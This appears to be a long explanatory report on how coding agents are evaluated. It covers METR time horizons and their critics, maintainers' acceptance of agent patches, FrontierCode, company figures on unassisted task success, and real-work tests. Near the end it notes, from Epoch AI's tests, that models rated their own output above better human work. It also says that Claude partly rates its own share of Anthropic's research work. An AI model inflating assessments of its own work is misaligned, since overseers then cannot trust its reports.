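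Contamination could still matter in the earlier results. In *Against the METR graph*, the most detailed published criticism of the measure, Witkin checked 35 of the 46 groups of HCAST tasks in the 2025 paper. Eleven of them had public solutions, and another ten had public tasks. When METR removed the public tasks from the later suite, most models' 50% horizons generally changed by only 5–10%.

The human times are uncertain too. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. Tasks with the longest recorded times are more likely to be ones whose length METR overestimated, so agents that solve them appear to have longer horizons than they do. METR's rough correction would lower the 50% horizons of the best models by about 30%, but METR can't rule out any reduction from zero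 to 60%.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis by a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, makes a different correction, which raises horizons by 28–47% rather than lowering them. It also accounts for people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out when it calculates task lengths. Horizons presumably rise because many of those who failed would have needed longer than those who succeeded. The two corrections address different problems, so both could be partly right, and it isn't clear whether the published horizons are too long or too short.

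Witkin objects that METR calculates its intervals as if the human times were exact, and argues that including their uncertainty would make the intervals enormous. METR acknowledges the omission. When ErnestScribbler included this uncertainty, the intervals for the horizons widened by only 14%, but that figure covers only errors that vary from task to task. If the testers as a group were slower or faster than usual by as much as people typically differ from one another, every horizon would be off by a factor of 2.3.

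The November update made the tasks longer but didn't solve this problem. Its human times are mostly estimates, as Faisal notes, and timing people properly would be expensive. At $75 an hour, having three people each complete one 40-hour task would cost $9,000, and 31 such tasks would cost $279,000 even if every attempt succeeded.

### How much the choice of curve matters

Until March 2026, METR's curve fitting mistakenly included a term that made every curve slightly too shallow. Removing it lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The 12-hour figure for Claude Opus 4.6 includes this correction, but the January figures do not.

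METR also tried about ten reasonable alternatives to the logistic curve, including some that allow for occasional failures on easy tasks. For recent models, these alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. METR then left out groups of similar tasks and checked how well each method predicted the results on them. A version that gives every model the same slope predicted best, so fitting a separate slope for each model, as METR does, may make the estimates worse. METR points out that the changes in the horizons generally stay within its published intervals, and that the choice of tasks matters more.

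*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) questions the assumption that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for an agent by the same amount. Fithian used results from 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks to estimate how difficulty for AI rises with human time. Difficulty hardly rises between two and 30 minutes, but rises steadily elsewhere. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the rapid growth in horizons while models were passing through the two-to-30-minute range may have required relatively little improvement.

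### Clean tasks and testers new to the project

METR's tasks are tidier than most real work. Kwa and colleagues list several differences, and Witkin bases an objection on them. Software can score every METR task, no other agents or people are involved, resources are seldom scarce, a single mistake rarely ruins the result, and nothing changes unless the agent changes it. In the hotel chain's live booking system, by contrast, guests keep making reservations while the agent works, and a bad command can delete those bookings.

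Kwa and colleagues scored the longer tasks on 16 features that make work "messy", and found that agents did worse on messier tasks of the same length. Witkin notes that no model in the 2025 paper succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half, and argues that this should have been the headline result. METR replies that performance improved at a similar rate on both halves, with no sign of a plateau on the messier one. That counters the claim that progress was confined to tidy tasks, but the lower success rate matters more than the trend to someone who wants to know whether today's agent can do a particular messy job.

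The testers also lacked knowledge that a project's own programmers would have. On a small set of METR's internal pull requests, outside contractors took 5–18 times as long as the code's maintainers. METR agrees that its figures probably overstate how long an expert would need, and recommends reading a two-hour task as one that would take a new employee or a freelancer two hours.

This matters a lot to anyone applying a horizon to their own work. Suppose the hotel's programmer, who knows the booking system well, uses the agent from the worked example. The agent's 80% horizon of 3.2 hours is the time a task would take somebody new to the code. If the programmer is five times faster than a newcomer, the agent would have an 80% chance of finishing jobs that take the programmer about 38 minutes. If the programmer is 18 times faster, those jobs would take the programmer about 11 minutes.

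Witkin suspects that the pay made the testers even slower. They earned $50–100 an hour, plus bonuses for success and for being the fastest, so a tester with no hope of being the fastest would earn more by taking longer. METR did ask them to hurry, and Witkin has no measurement of how much time the pay scheme added.

Kwa and colleagues argue that the trend would hold even if the human times were off by a large factor. If the testers took five times too long on every task, each horizon would be five times too long, but the doubling time would stay the same. If horizons double every 3.6 months, agents would reach any given horizon about eight months later than the chart indicates.

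Witkin replies that the error probably isn't the same for every task, because expertise saves much more time on long tasks than on one-minute tasks. If METR's times were right for one-minute tasks but five times too long for 16-hour tasks, an apparent 960-fold increase in task length would really be 192-fold. The doubling time would be 4.7 months instead of 3.6, about 30% longer, but growth would still be very fast.

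ErnestScribbler's doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, but ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test whether METR tended to give harder tasks to stronger testers. If it did, the long tasks would look shorter than they are, and the true growth would be faster than the published trend.

### A long record of one kind of work

The time horizon is the best long-run record of progress in coding agents. It is one of the few measures that can compare a model from 2019 with one from 2026, because METR could add longer tasks and keep the same unit, while SWE-bench Verified neared saturation. The doubling time has also held up under reanalysis.

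It has been less useful for predicting dates. In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues extended the trend of doubling every seven months and predicted that the horizon would reach one month of work (167 hours) between late 2028 and early 2031. If the working week reported in November means a 50% horizon of about 40 hours, doubling every 3.6 months would bring it to 167 hours around the middle of 2027. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the best horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. By March, after the result for Claude Opus 4.6, Cotra's guess was over 100 hours.

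The unit may stop making sense for very long tasks. Cotra observes that several people couldn't usefully split the debugging of one failing test, since each step depends on the last. But on a month-long project, such as a new booking system for the hotel chain, one programmer could build the payments while another built the room calendar. Such a project may consist largely of week-long tasks, and an agent that can finish those might be able to keep going on a project of any size.

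Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because dividing a project so cleanly is itself hard and might take two months for a six-month project. One of Cotra's colleagues has proposed a better measure of difficulty: the time a large team would need. By that measure, the booking system's difficulty would depend on its longest chain of steps that must be done in order, however many separate parts it had.

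An agent's horizon also depends on how well the work is specified. Cotra thinks that in early 2026, when agents' measured horizon was about 12 hours, they could already do more than 100 hours' worth of human work on extremely well-specified projects, such as writing a compiler. On less clearly defined work, the horizon is shorter than the measured one. Naam (2026) calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are more than 30 times as long as those OpenAI and Google report for their own work at an 80% success rate.

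The hotel chain can treat a longer horizon as a reason to try the agent on longer jobs. To find out which ones the agent can finish, the chain would need to time its own programmers on a range of jobs, run the agent several times on each, and have someone review the results that can't be checked with tests.

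## Checking whether maintainers would accept the code

A project's maintainers might reject a patch even if it passes every hidden test. Suppose the hotel chain's agent corrects the departure date on the booking page by writing a new date function, although the project already has one that the invoices use. Both functions give the right answer today. But if the chain later changes its rule for guests who leave after midnight, a programmer might update one function and overlook the other, and the bookings would no longer match the invoices.

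Maintainers read patches with such later changes in mind. They want a patch to be readable, change only what the task requires, follow the project's conventions and reuse its existing code. They also want it to include tests that would catch the fault if it came back, and to avoid harming the rest of the system. Hidden tests can detect some of that harm but reveal little about the other qualities.

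These problems remain even when nobody reviews the code. A person or agent will have to change it later and work out why there are two date functions. A team that plans to install patches without reading them therefore needs to know how many a maintainer would have rejected.

### METR's test with four maintainers

In a study published in March 2026, METR asked four maintainers whether they would accept code written by AI agents. Two were from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, one was from Sphinx, which generates documentation, and one was from the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 pull requests that agents had written for 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The agents used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

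The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, as they normally would, without knowing who had written each one. They accepted each patch or requested changes, and gave their main reason for any rejection. The main analysis uses patches that had passed the benchmark's tests, on the assumption that maintainers would reject all the others. To check this assumption, the maintainers also reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a valid patch for only one of those issues.

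Reviewers can be inconsistent or unusually strict, so METR mixed in 47 human patches that the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%. For example, an acceptance rate of 34% is adjusted to 50%.

Before this adjustment, the maintainers rejected between half and two-thirds of the patches that had passed the tests, depending on the model. After the adjustment, METR puts the rejected share at roughly half. The adjusted acceptance rate was, on average across the five models, 24 percentage points below the benchmark score.

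The maintainers' reasons fell into three main groups:

- poor code quality, such as long-winded code or code that ignored the project's standards
- damage to other code in the project
- a failure of the core function, meaning that the patch didn't resolve the issue or had bugs of its own

The kinds of problems varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing patches failed at their core function. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality, where GPT-5 was well behind the Claude models.

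Few of the rejected patches seem to have been nearly ready to merge. The maintainers also estimated how close each patch was to one they could merge. Even when METR counted every patch that was at least 80% of the way there as a success, the adjusted scores were about half the benchmark scores.

The standard for success also affects the time horizon. METR estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's 50% horizon at about 50 minutes when success meant passing the tests, and about eight minutes when a maintainer had to accept the patch. Both figures are rough because the tasks in SWE-bench Verified don't vary much in length.

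### How far METR's result carries over

A human contributor whose pull request is rejected normally gets comments and tries again. The agents had one attempt and no comments, so METR does not claim they were incapable of writing acceptable patches. It expects better instructions could solve many of the quality problems. The one-attempt rate is still the relevant one for a team that installs patches without reading them, because nobody would ask for a revision.

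The newest of the five models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out more than a year ago. Today's agents may do better, but it is hard to estimate how much better from this study. Acceptance by maintainers rose about 10 percentage points a year more slowly than benchmark scores, but most of that difference disappeared when METR left out GPT-5, the only model that hadn't led the field at its release.

Maintainers normally have automated checks of style and behaviour, but in this review they had only the assurance that a patch had passed the tests. They also ignored the usual requirement that a patch include its own tests, which favoured the agents. Some may have recognised the human patches, since their projects had already merged them. That could have raised the 68% acceptance rate for human patches and made the agents look worse by comparison.

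The 68% baseline comes from 47 patches, so its margin of error is about 13 points either way. METR does not include this uncertainty in its intervals. A raw acceptance rate of 34% would adjust to 62% if the true baseline were 55%, or to 42% if it were 81%.

The gap between the test pass rate and the maintainers' acceptance rate also varied by project, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. Only one person reviewed the pytest patches, so we can't tell whether the project or the reviewer has unusually high standards. All three projects had a gap, but its size is a poor guide to what another team should expect.

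### How FrontierCode scores a maintainer's judgement

Asking maintainers to review every new agent's patches would be slow and expensive. For FrontierCode, a benchmark from the company Cognition, maintainers write down their standards once so that software can apply those standards to any number of patches. Cognition sells the coding agent Devin and trains its own models, so it has a commercial interest in the results.

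*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks from 36 open-source repositories. More than 20 of the repositories' maintainers wrote the tasks and scoring criteria and spent over 40 hours on each task. The instructions are about a third as long as those in SWE-bench Pro and come with the project's rules on testing and style. The agent has to infer the rest from the code, as a human contributor would.

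| What the benchmark checks | How it checks |
|---|---|
| The patch solves the problem | Runs hidden tests |
| The project still builds, works and meets its style rules | Runs the project's own commands |
| The agent's own tests are useful | Runs them on the original code, where they should fail |
| The patch stays within the task | Limits which files and how many lines may change |
| The code is readable and follows conventions | A language model grades the patch against a written criterion |

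The check on the agent's tests catches tests that would pass whatever the code did. It doesn't guarantee that a test is good, because a test that calls a function added by the patch will fail on the original code only because the function isn't there yet. The limits on scope serve a similar purpose to edit precision, but the maintainer sets them in advance for each task.

Some criteria are blockers, meaning that a maintainer would refuse to merge a patch that failed any of them. Such a patch scores zero. Any other patch's score depends on how many of the criteria it meets, weighted by importance. If six of an agent's ten attempts clear every blocker, and those six average 80% of the available marks, the agent's pass rate is 60% and its overall score is 48%.

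Blockers can be strict. In one task, the agent has to create a single function for printing warnings and use it throughout a C++ project. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent the first line through the new function and printed the others directly. The output is the same, but if somebody later redirects the function's output to a file, only the first line of each warning will go there. The maintainer made this a blocker, so those patches scored zero.

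Each task's author looks for gaps in the criteria by trying to get a passing score with a deliberately wrong or incomplete solution. The author also writes a valid solution that differs from the reference, to check that the criteria accept it. Finally, the author writes four solutions of varying quality, whose scores should range from 0 to 100%.

Lu and colleagues report that these precautions worked, but they describe the result in two ways. They say in one place that FrontierCode has an 81% lower rate of false passes than SWE-bench Pro, and in another that it makes 81% fewer errors, counting both false passes and false failures, than other leading benchmarks. An 81% reduction can still leave a noticeable number of errors. For example, it would lower an error rate of 30% to 5.7%. Outsiders can't repeat the comparison because Cognition keeps the tasks private to prevent contamination. Epoch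 AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page labels the benchmark "Not enough info".

### Three versions that do not form a trend

In June 2026, the best model scored 13.4% on FrontierCode. In November, the best score Anthropic reported was 49.1%, for Claude Fable 5.2. The two scores come from different sets of tasks, so the difference between them doesn't measure how much agents improved.

| Version | Month (2026) | Tasks | Model | Result |
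|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | June | Diamond, the 50 hardest | Claude Opus 4.8 | 13.4% |
| 1.0 | June | Main, the 100 hardest | Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.3% |
| 1.0 | June | Extended, all 150 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 51.8% |
| 1.1 | July | Main | Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.5% |
| 1.1 | October | Main | Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% |
| 2.0 | October | New, larger tasks | Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% |
| 2.0 | November | New, larger tasks | Claude Fable 5.2 | 49.1% |

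Results for Claude Opus 4.8 alone range from 13.4% to 51.8%. The June figures imply that it scored about 87% on the 50 easiest tasks, so the 13.4% is low largely because the Diamond subset leaves out the easier tasks.

Version 1.1 lets agents use the internet but gives zero to any run that looked up the solution. *SWE-1.7* (Pan, Baronio and colleagues, 2026) lists Claude Opus 4.8 at 46.5% on the Main subset, 12 points above the model's June score. The paper labels its figures as pass rates, and a pass rate can't be lower than the matching score, so part of the rise may come from a change of measure.

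According to Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), the reference solutions in the new version change 67% more files and 89% more lines than those in version 1.1. The new version also has more criteria for thoroughness. For example, if an instruction mentions a bug in one part of the code and the same bug exists in a related part, the agent should fix both. All eight models that Cognition ran on both versions scored 9 to 27 points lower on 2.0.

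In September, Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) reported that its new model scored 50.0% on version 1.1, within a point of Claude Fable 5.1, a difference that could easily be chance with 100 tasks. On version 2.0, SWE-2 scored 23.9% and fell from third to sixth among the eight models. Cognition published this result, which counts against the suspicion that it designed the new version to favour its own product. The result also shows that a model can come close to the leaders on one set of maintainers' tasks and fall far behind on a harder one.

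Claude Fable 5.2's score of 49.1% means that it cleared every blocker in at least that share of attempts, since patches that pass can still lose marks. Up to about half of its patches would therefore have needed more work. However, the standard may be higher than the one maintainers apply in practice. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the change that the project merged, often because checking had exposed a fault in the original. In one case, an agent found a security hole in the merged code, and Cognition reported it to the maintainers.

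### Agents' pull requests in public projects

Real pull requests show what maintainers do when their decisions have consequences. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found that maintainers accepted 77% of agents' pull requests, but this rate depends heavily on Codex, which submitted nearly two-thirds of the 9,428 pull requests.

| Agent | Pull requests | Merged |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 6,057 | 90% |
| Claude Code | 219 | 76% |
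| GitHub Copilot | 1,259 | 69% |
| Cursor | 541 | 54% |
| Devin | 1,355 | 38% |

Without Codex, the rate falls to about 55%. This doesn't show that Codex writes the best code, because the agents worked in different projects on different tasks. Their users may also have behaved differently. If one agent's users discard bad patches before opening a pull request, and another agent opens pull requests by itself, the first will have a higher acceptance rate even if both agents write equally good code.

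People mostly gave the agents repetitive, well-structured work. Maintainers generally accepted narrow, clearly defined changes more often than changes that required a broad understanding of the project. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues divided each project's period of agent use into four equal parts. Acceptance rates stayed fairly stable across the four parts, although the rates for different kinds of task were closer together by the last one.

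Acceptance can understate or overstate a patch's quality. A maintainer may reject a sound patch because somebody else has already fixed the problem or because the project no longer needs the feature. A busy maintainer may also merge a patch after a quick look, or rewrite half of it before merging, and in both cases it will be recorded as accepted.

Bugs introduced by merged code are therefore useful evidence too. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues compared 2,275 merged pull requests from agents with 2,275 from people and checked which had introduced bugs. The agents' changes were about as likely as people's to introduce bugs, or less likely, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. But maintainers had already rejected the worst patches, and the agents had probably received easier work. The result supports using agents for routine changes with a reviewer, but it doesn't show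 what would happen without one.

### When reviewers disagree

In METR's study, maintainers accepted 68% of human patches that had already been merged, which shows how much their decisions can vary. On average, they rated these patches 90% of the way to acceptable, so the disagreements seem to have been mostly about the last details. Standards may also have changed since the original merge.

A team can measure disagreement more directly by giving two reviewers the same patches. METR had two maintainers for scikit-learn, but divided the patches between them. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

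κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two of the hotel chain's programmers review the same 100 patches and each accepts 60. If each chose their 60 at random, they would still agree on about 52 patches. If they agree on 76, kappa is (0.76 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.5. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

When reviewers agree so little, an agent's acceptance rate depends heavily on who reviews its work. Before testing any agents, the chain could ask both programmers which problems would make them refuse a patch, and settle the differences. FrontierCode's blockers serve this purpose. Another C++ programmer might have accepted the split warnings, but every agent is at least judged by the same rule.

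### Replacing the reviewer with rules or a model

Ordinary software can check some of what a maintainer looks for if it is written as rules. In *SWE-NFI*, Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026) test agents on improvements that should leave a program's behaviour unchanged, such as clearer documentation, better error handling or simpler logic. They took 188 tasks from merged pull requests in Python projects and wrote 92 rules. One rule requires descriptions for at least 80% of functions, and another limits how deeply conditions can be nested.

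The software first checks that the agent has preserved important features of the original code. The best of eight agent set-ups passed these checks 70.0% of the time, and tasks that spanned several files were harder. Patches that passed are scored by the change in the percentage of relevant rules that the code satisfies. On simplifying logic, the agents' average gains ranged from 0.0 to 1.3 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for the human programmers.

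The programmers' gain was very small, averaging 1.5 points. Each of the 14 rules for logic is worth about 7 points, so they gained roughly one rule in every five tasks. Yet maintainers had found all of these changes worth merging. The rules give the same result every time, but they probably miss most of what the programmers were trying to improve.

A language model can judge qualities that are hard to turn into rules, such as whether a new function duplicates an old one. Lu and colleagues use models for this and to adapt hidden tests to each patch, so that a correct solution doesn't fail because it uses a different function name. Adapting the tests reduces false failures but could add false passes, because the model might remove a check that the patch should have failed.

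Before a team relies on a model to grade patches, it should test the model on patches that its maintainers have already judged. Suppose the maintainers accepted 50 of 100 patches. The model accepts 45 of those and 15 of the 50 they rejected, so it agrees with them 80% of the time, slightly more often than the hotel chain's two programmers agreed with each other. But the maintainers had rejected a quarter of the 60 patches that the model accepted, and all 15 would go live if the model were the only reviewer.

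## Comparing benchmark scores with results on real work

Companies that build coding agents also use them, so their records show how often agents finish real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on 18 November 2026, estimates how often agents complete tasks for the company's researchers without human intervention, which is called unassisted success. EconoTimes gives the estimates for two task lengths.

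| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The kind of task mattered more than its length. From August to mid-October, the rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing model-serving code.

### How OpenAI decides that a task succeeded

OpenAI's earlier report with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (September 2026), describes an "agentic classifier", an AI agent that judges whether each task succeeded. OpenAI excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes. The November comparison uses an updated method.

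Leaving out uncertain outcomes can change the result considerably. Suppose researchers delegate 100 tasks to agents, the outcome of 20 is unclear, and the agents finish 37 of the other 80 unaided. The published rate of unaided completion would be 46%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 37% to 57%.

Counting only unassisted successes is also stricter than counting all successes. In the September data, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one intervention, so the overall success rate was more than twice the unaided rate. If that was still true in October, an unaided rate of 35% would mean that agents and researchers together completed over 70% of these tasks. Which figure is relevant to a team depends on whether it keeps a programmer at hand or leaves the agent running overnight.

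The researcher may have intervened to correct a mistake, answer a sensible question or suggest a better idea. Some of those tasks would have succeeded without help, so the unaided rate probably understates what the agents could have done alone.

### How a change in delegation can look like progress

OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents between March and October. Such a change could raise the success rate even if the agents did not improve. Suppose agents succeed on 60% of routine tasks and 10% of difficult ones in both months. If routine tasks rise from 26% of those delegated in March to 72% in October, the overall success rate doubles from 23% to 46%.

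There is some evidence of a shift in this direction. OpenAI's September report found that monitoring, where agents succeed most often, was among the uses of agents that grew most between January and August.

People also seem to be giving agents bigger tasks, which would have the opposite effect. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, covers Codex users outside OpenAI. In the first half of 2026, the share of individual users who had submitted at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold. OpenAI groups tasks by length, which removes part of this effect, but a three-hour task in October may still be harder than a three-hour task in March. The figures can't show which effect was larger.

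An evaluator can remove part of the bias by calculating a success rate for each kind of task and averaging those rates with the same weights in both months. This doesn't correct for people choosing easier or harder tasks within each kind. A more reliable check is to save a sample of the March tasks, with the code as it stood then, and give them to the October agent.

### Why the companies' figures can't be ranked

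Google DeepMind reported in October that about 88% of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but Google DeepMind saw no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. So the share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of how much work people can hand over to AI.

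Anthropic uses another measure: the share of its AI research and development work that Claude leads, meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (The Rundown AI, 2026) reports that this share was 26% in August, up from under 1% in February. The ratings come partly from Claude itself.

| Company | What the figure counts | Result |
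|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Delegated tasks of 2–4 hours that agents finished unaided | 46% in October |
| Google DeepMind | Code changes that needed no human steering or contribution | About 12% in October |
| Anthropic | Work, weighted by human working time, in which Claude did most of the task | 26% in August |

These figures don't show that OpenAI has the best agents. Its researchers had already decided that each task was worth giving to an agent, while Google DeepMind's figure describes code changes in general. Developers at Google may also steer agents out of habit or because company rules require it. Anthropic's 26% includes work that a person supervised throughout, which OpenAI's measure might not count as unassisted.

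### Is the gap really 33-fold?

Naam, writing in November, argues that benchmarks greatly exaggerate how long a task an agent can finish in practice. The argument compares time horizons at an 80% success rate and has three steps:

1. Estimate each model's horizon on METR's tasks from its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one number.
2. Estimate the horizon inside OpenAI and Google from the companies' own data.
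3. Divide the first by the second.

Naam estimates that, when the models are matched, the benchmark horizon is 33 times as long as the horizon on real work at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google. Naam also estimates that the best benchmark horizon on 1 September was 26.7 hours, which is 133 times the horizon of about 12 minutes inside OpenAI and 177 times the horizon of about 9 minutes inside Google.

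**The benchmark horizons are estimates.** Naam derives them from the index instead of METR's own runs, and the first critique he lists is that the index may not be the ideal measure. The index mixes different skills. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee shows that the model scores 166 overall, but 170 on mathematics and 164 on software engineering, so its overall score may make its coding horizon look too long.

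The resulting error is probably small compared with the gap. If a model's horizon doubles with every four points on the index, a score two points too high would lengthen the estimated horizon by about 40%. A 33-fold error would require a score about 20 points too high.

**Estimating the company horizons also requires extrapolation.** OpenAI's published bands allow a rough check. If 2.8 and 5.7 hours are typical task lengths for the two bands, fitting METR's curve to the October success rates gives a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. The 80% figure is close to Naam's 12 minutes, so his low figure is not an arithmetic error. But it is much less certain than the 50% figure, because it extrapolates from success rates on tasks of two to eight hours to tasks of a few minutes.

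Measuring at 80% success rather than 50% also widens the gap. If Naam's ratio of 33 uses the same 12-minute figure, the benchmark horizon at 80% is about 6.6 hours. METR's 50% horizons are typically about five times its 80% horizons, so the benchmark horizon at 50% would be about 33 hours, or 15 times the 2.2 hours from OpenAI's data.

**Some delegated tasks may be impossible.** A researcher might ask an agent to speed up a program that is already as fast as it can be, or to use data that no longer exists. Benchmark builders try to remove such tasks, but real work can still include them. They greatly affect an 80% horizon, because if more than 20% of tasks are impossible, no agent can reach 80% success at any task length.

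The table shows the same rough calculation for OpenAI. It excludes an assumed share of impossible tasks, using the same share for both bands and both months.

| Assumed share of impossible tasks | 80% horizon, March | 80% horizon, October | What remains of the 33-fold gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 33-fold |
| 15% | 17 minutes | 34 minutes | 16-fold |
| 30% | 25 minutes | 78 minutes | 7-fold |

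OpenAI has not published the real share. Even 30% would leave a considerable gap, though, so impossible tasks alone probably don't explain it.

They also bear on Naam's claim that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predicted. The 80% horizon in the table rises by about a quarter between March and October if no tasks are assumed to be impossible, but triples if 30% are. The 50% horizon, which depends less on this assumption, rises from about 50 minutes to 2.2 hours, doubling roughly every five months. That is slower than the 3.6-month doubling time reported for benchmark tasks, but still fast.

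**Task lengths may not be comparable between the two data sets.** METR bases its task lengths on how long people new to the code take, and on METR's own pull requests, contractors took 5–18 times as long as maintainers. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who knows the project, this difference alone would shrink a 33-fold gap to between 2-fold and 7-fold. Even a fivefold difference, combined with a 30% share of impossible tasks, would explain nearly all of the gap.

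Researchers at OpenAI can keep for themselves the tasks they expect an agent to fail, while METR runs every agent on every task in its suite. If the researchers also gave agents those tasks, the success rate inside OpenAI would probably be lower and the gap between it and METR's results wider.

Naam also lists the objection that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies. Outsiders can't settle this. METR had unusual access to the company for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said the redactions removed confidential information that could help other AI developers. According to The Rundown AI, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined benchmark tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, and thought that AI assistance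 probably explained most of the increase. This figure measures the speed of progress, not the success rate on delegated work. Naam calls on Anthropic to publish data like OpenAI's.

Naam is right that a benchmark horizon is not the length of job an agent can finish in an office. The ratio of 33 is much less well supported, because plausible changes in the assumptions reduce it to below 10. A team would learn more from its own success rates on two-hour tasks than from dividing METR's horizon by 33.

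### Real projects with people as judges

Other researchers give agents real work and have people judge the results. For the *Remote Labor Index* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues collected freelance projects that clients had paid people to do. An agent succeeds on a project if its work is at least as good as the freelancer's. In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported success rates of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

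The rise is much too large to be due to chance, and it was measured on work that people had paid for. But a client who gave every project to Claude Fable 5.2 would still have received worse work than a professional's on nearly three in five projects. The index also covers many kinds of freelance work besides programming, so a software team can't treat 41.3% as its own likely success rate.

The size of one model's lead over another can depend on the tasks. Claude Fable 5.2 scored only 4 points more than Claude Opus 5.5 on FrontierCode 2.0, the benchmark built from maintainers' standards, but 20 points more on the Remote Labor Index.

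Epoch AI tested models on tasks its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The models had to gather the background they needed and use tools, and Epoch AI judged their work by the standard it expects of people. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average score of 65%.

In November, Hong repeated the exercise with newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). Claude Fable 5.2 scored 82% on the work tasks and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 65%, although the two were roughly level at the top of Epoch AI's index.

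None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. The average score gives credit for the parts of a task that a model did well, so a report that scores 82% may still contain a wrong main finding, which somebody has to find and correct. On research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas, stick with their first attempt and miss the most important results. They also rated their own output above better human work, which is a reason not to let a model grade itself.

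These tests cover one organisation and a small range of work, little of it ordinary programming. They are good evidence that models with equal benchmark scores can perform differently on real work, but they don't show how large the difference would be for a company maintaining a booking system.

### Whether AI makes developers faster

A correct patch saves no time if writing the instructions and checking the result takes longer than doing the work by hand. METR tested whether AI saves time by running a trial in which it randomly chose the tasks on which developers could use AI. Using data from February to June 2025, it found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers about 20% slower on projects they knew well.

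That result describes early-2025 tools and is now out of date. METR began a larger trial in August 2025, but Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) concluded in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that the trial's data gave an unreliable signal. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably changed who volunteered.

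Some developers who did join withheld the tasks they expected AI to help with most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours without AI, and AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the rest. Across all ten, AI saves 25% of the time. If the developer withholds three of the five tasks that AI speeds up, AI saves only 14% of the time on the remaining seven. The trial would understate the benefit even though it assigned every submitted task at random.

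Adding up task times also overstates the time a developer spends when several agents run at once. If three one-hour tasks overlap completely, the developer has spent one hour, but the total comes to three.

METR's *Progress Report* (early 2026) says that the newer data suggests a material speed-up and that the true effect was probably larger than the raw figures show, though METR does not consider those figures a reliable measure of its size. The earlier finding of a slowdown is therefore no longer a good reason to expect agents to waste time, but no equally rigorous estimate has replaced it.

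In METR's November pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), everyone worked on speeding up the same model-training script, which avoids the problem of developers choosing which tasks to include. METR randomly gave each person either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, and eight hours of active working time. Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

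Developers who dislike working without AI have less reason to refuse to take part, because everyone gets a model. But the pilot only compares two models, so it doesn't measure how much faster either is than a person working alone. Speeding up a script also means improving a clear number, unlike most of the work Epoch AI tested.

### Where agents have matched or replaced people

Agents can be very useful to people who still have to help them. OpenAI's September report describes several teams that held office hours to help researchers with faulty experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. For its November report, OpenAI asked 101 people what they would give up to keep their agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount, according to The Rundown AI. The choice was hypothetical, but people probably would not have given that answer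 if the agents were mostly wasting researchers' time.

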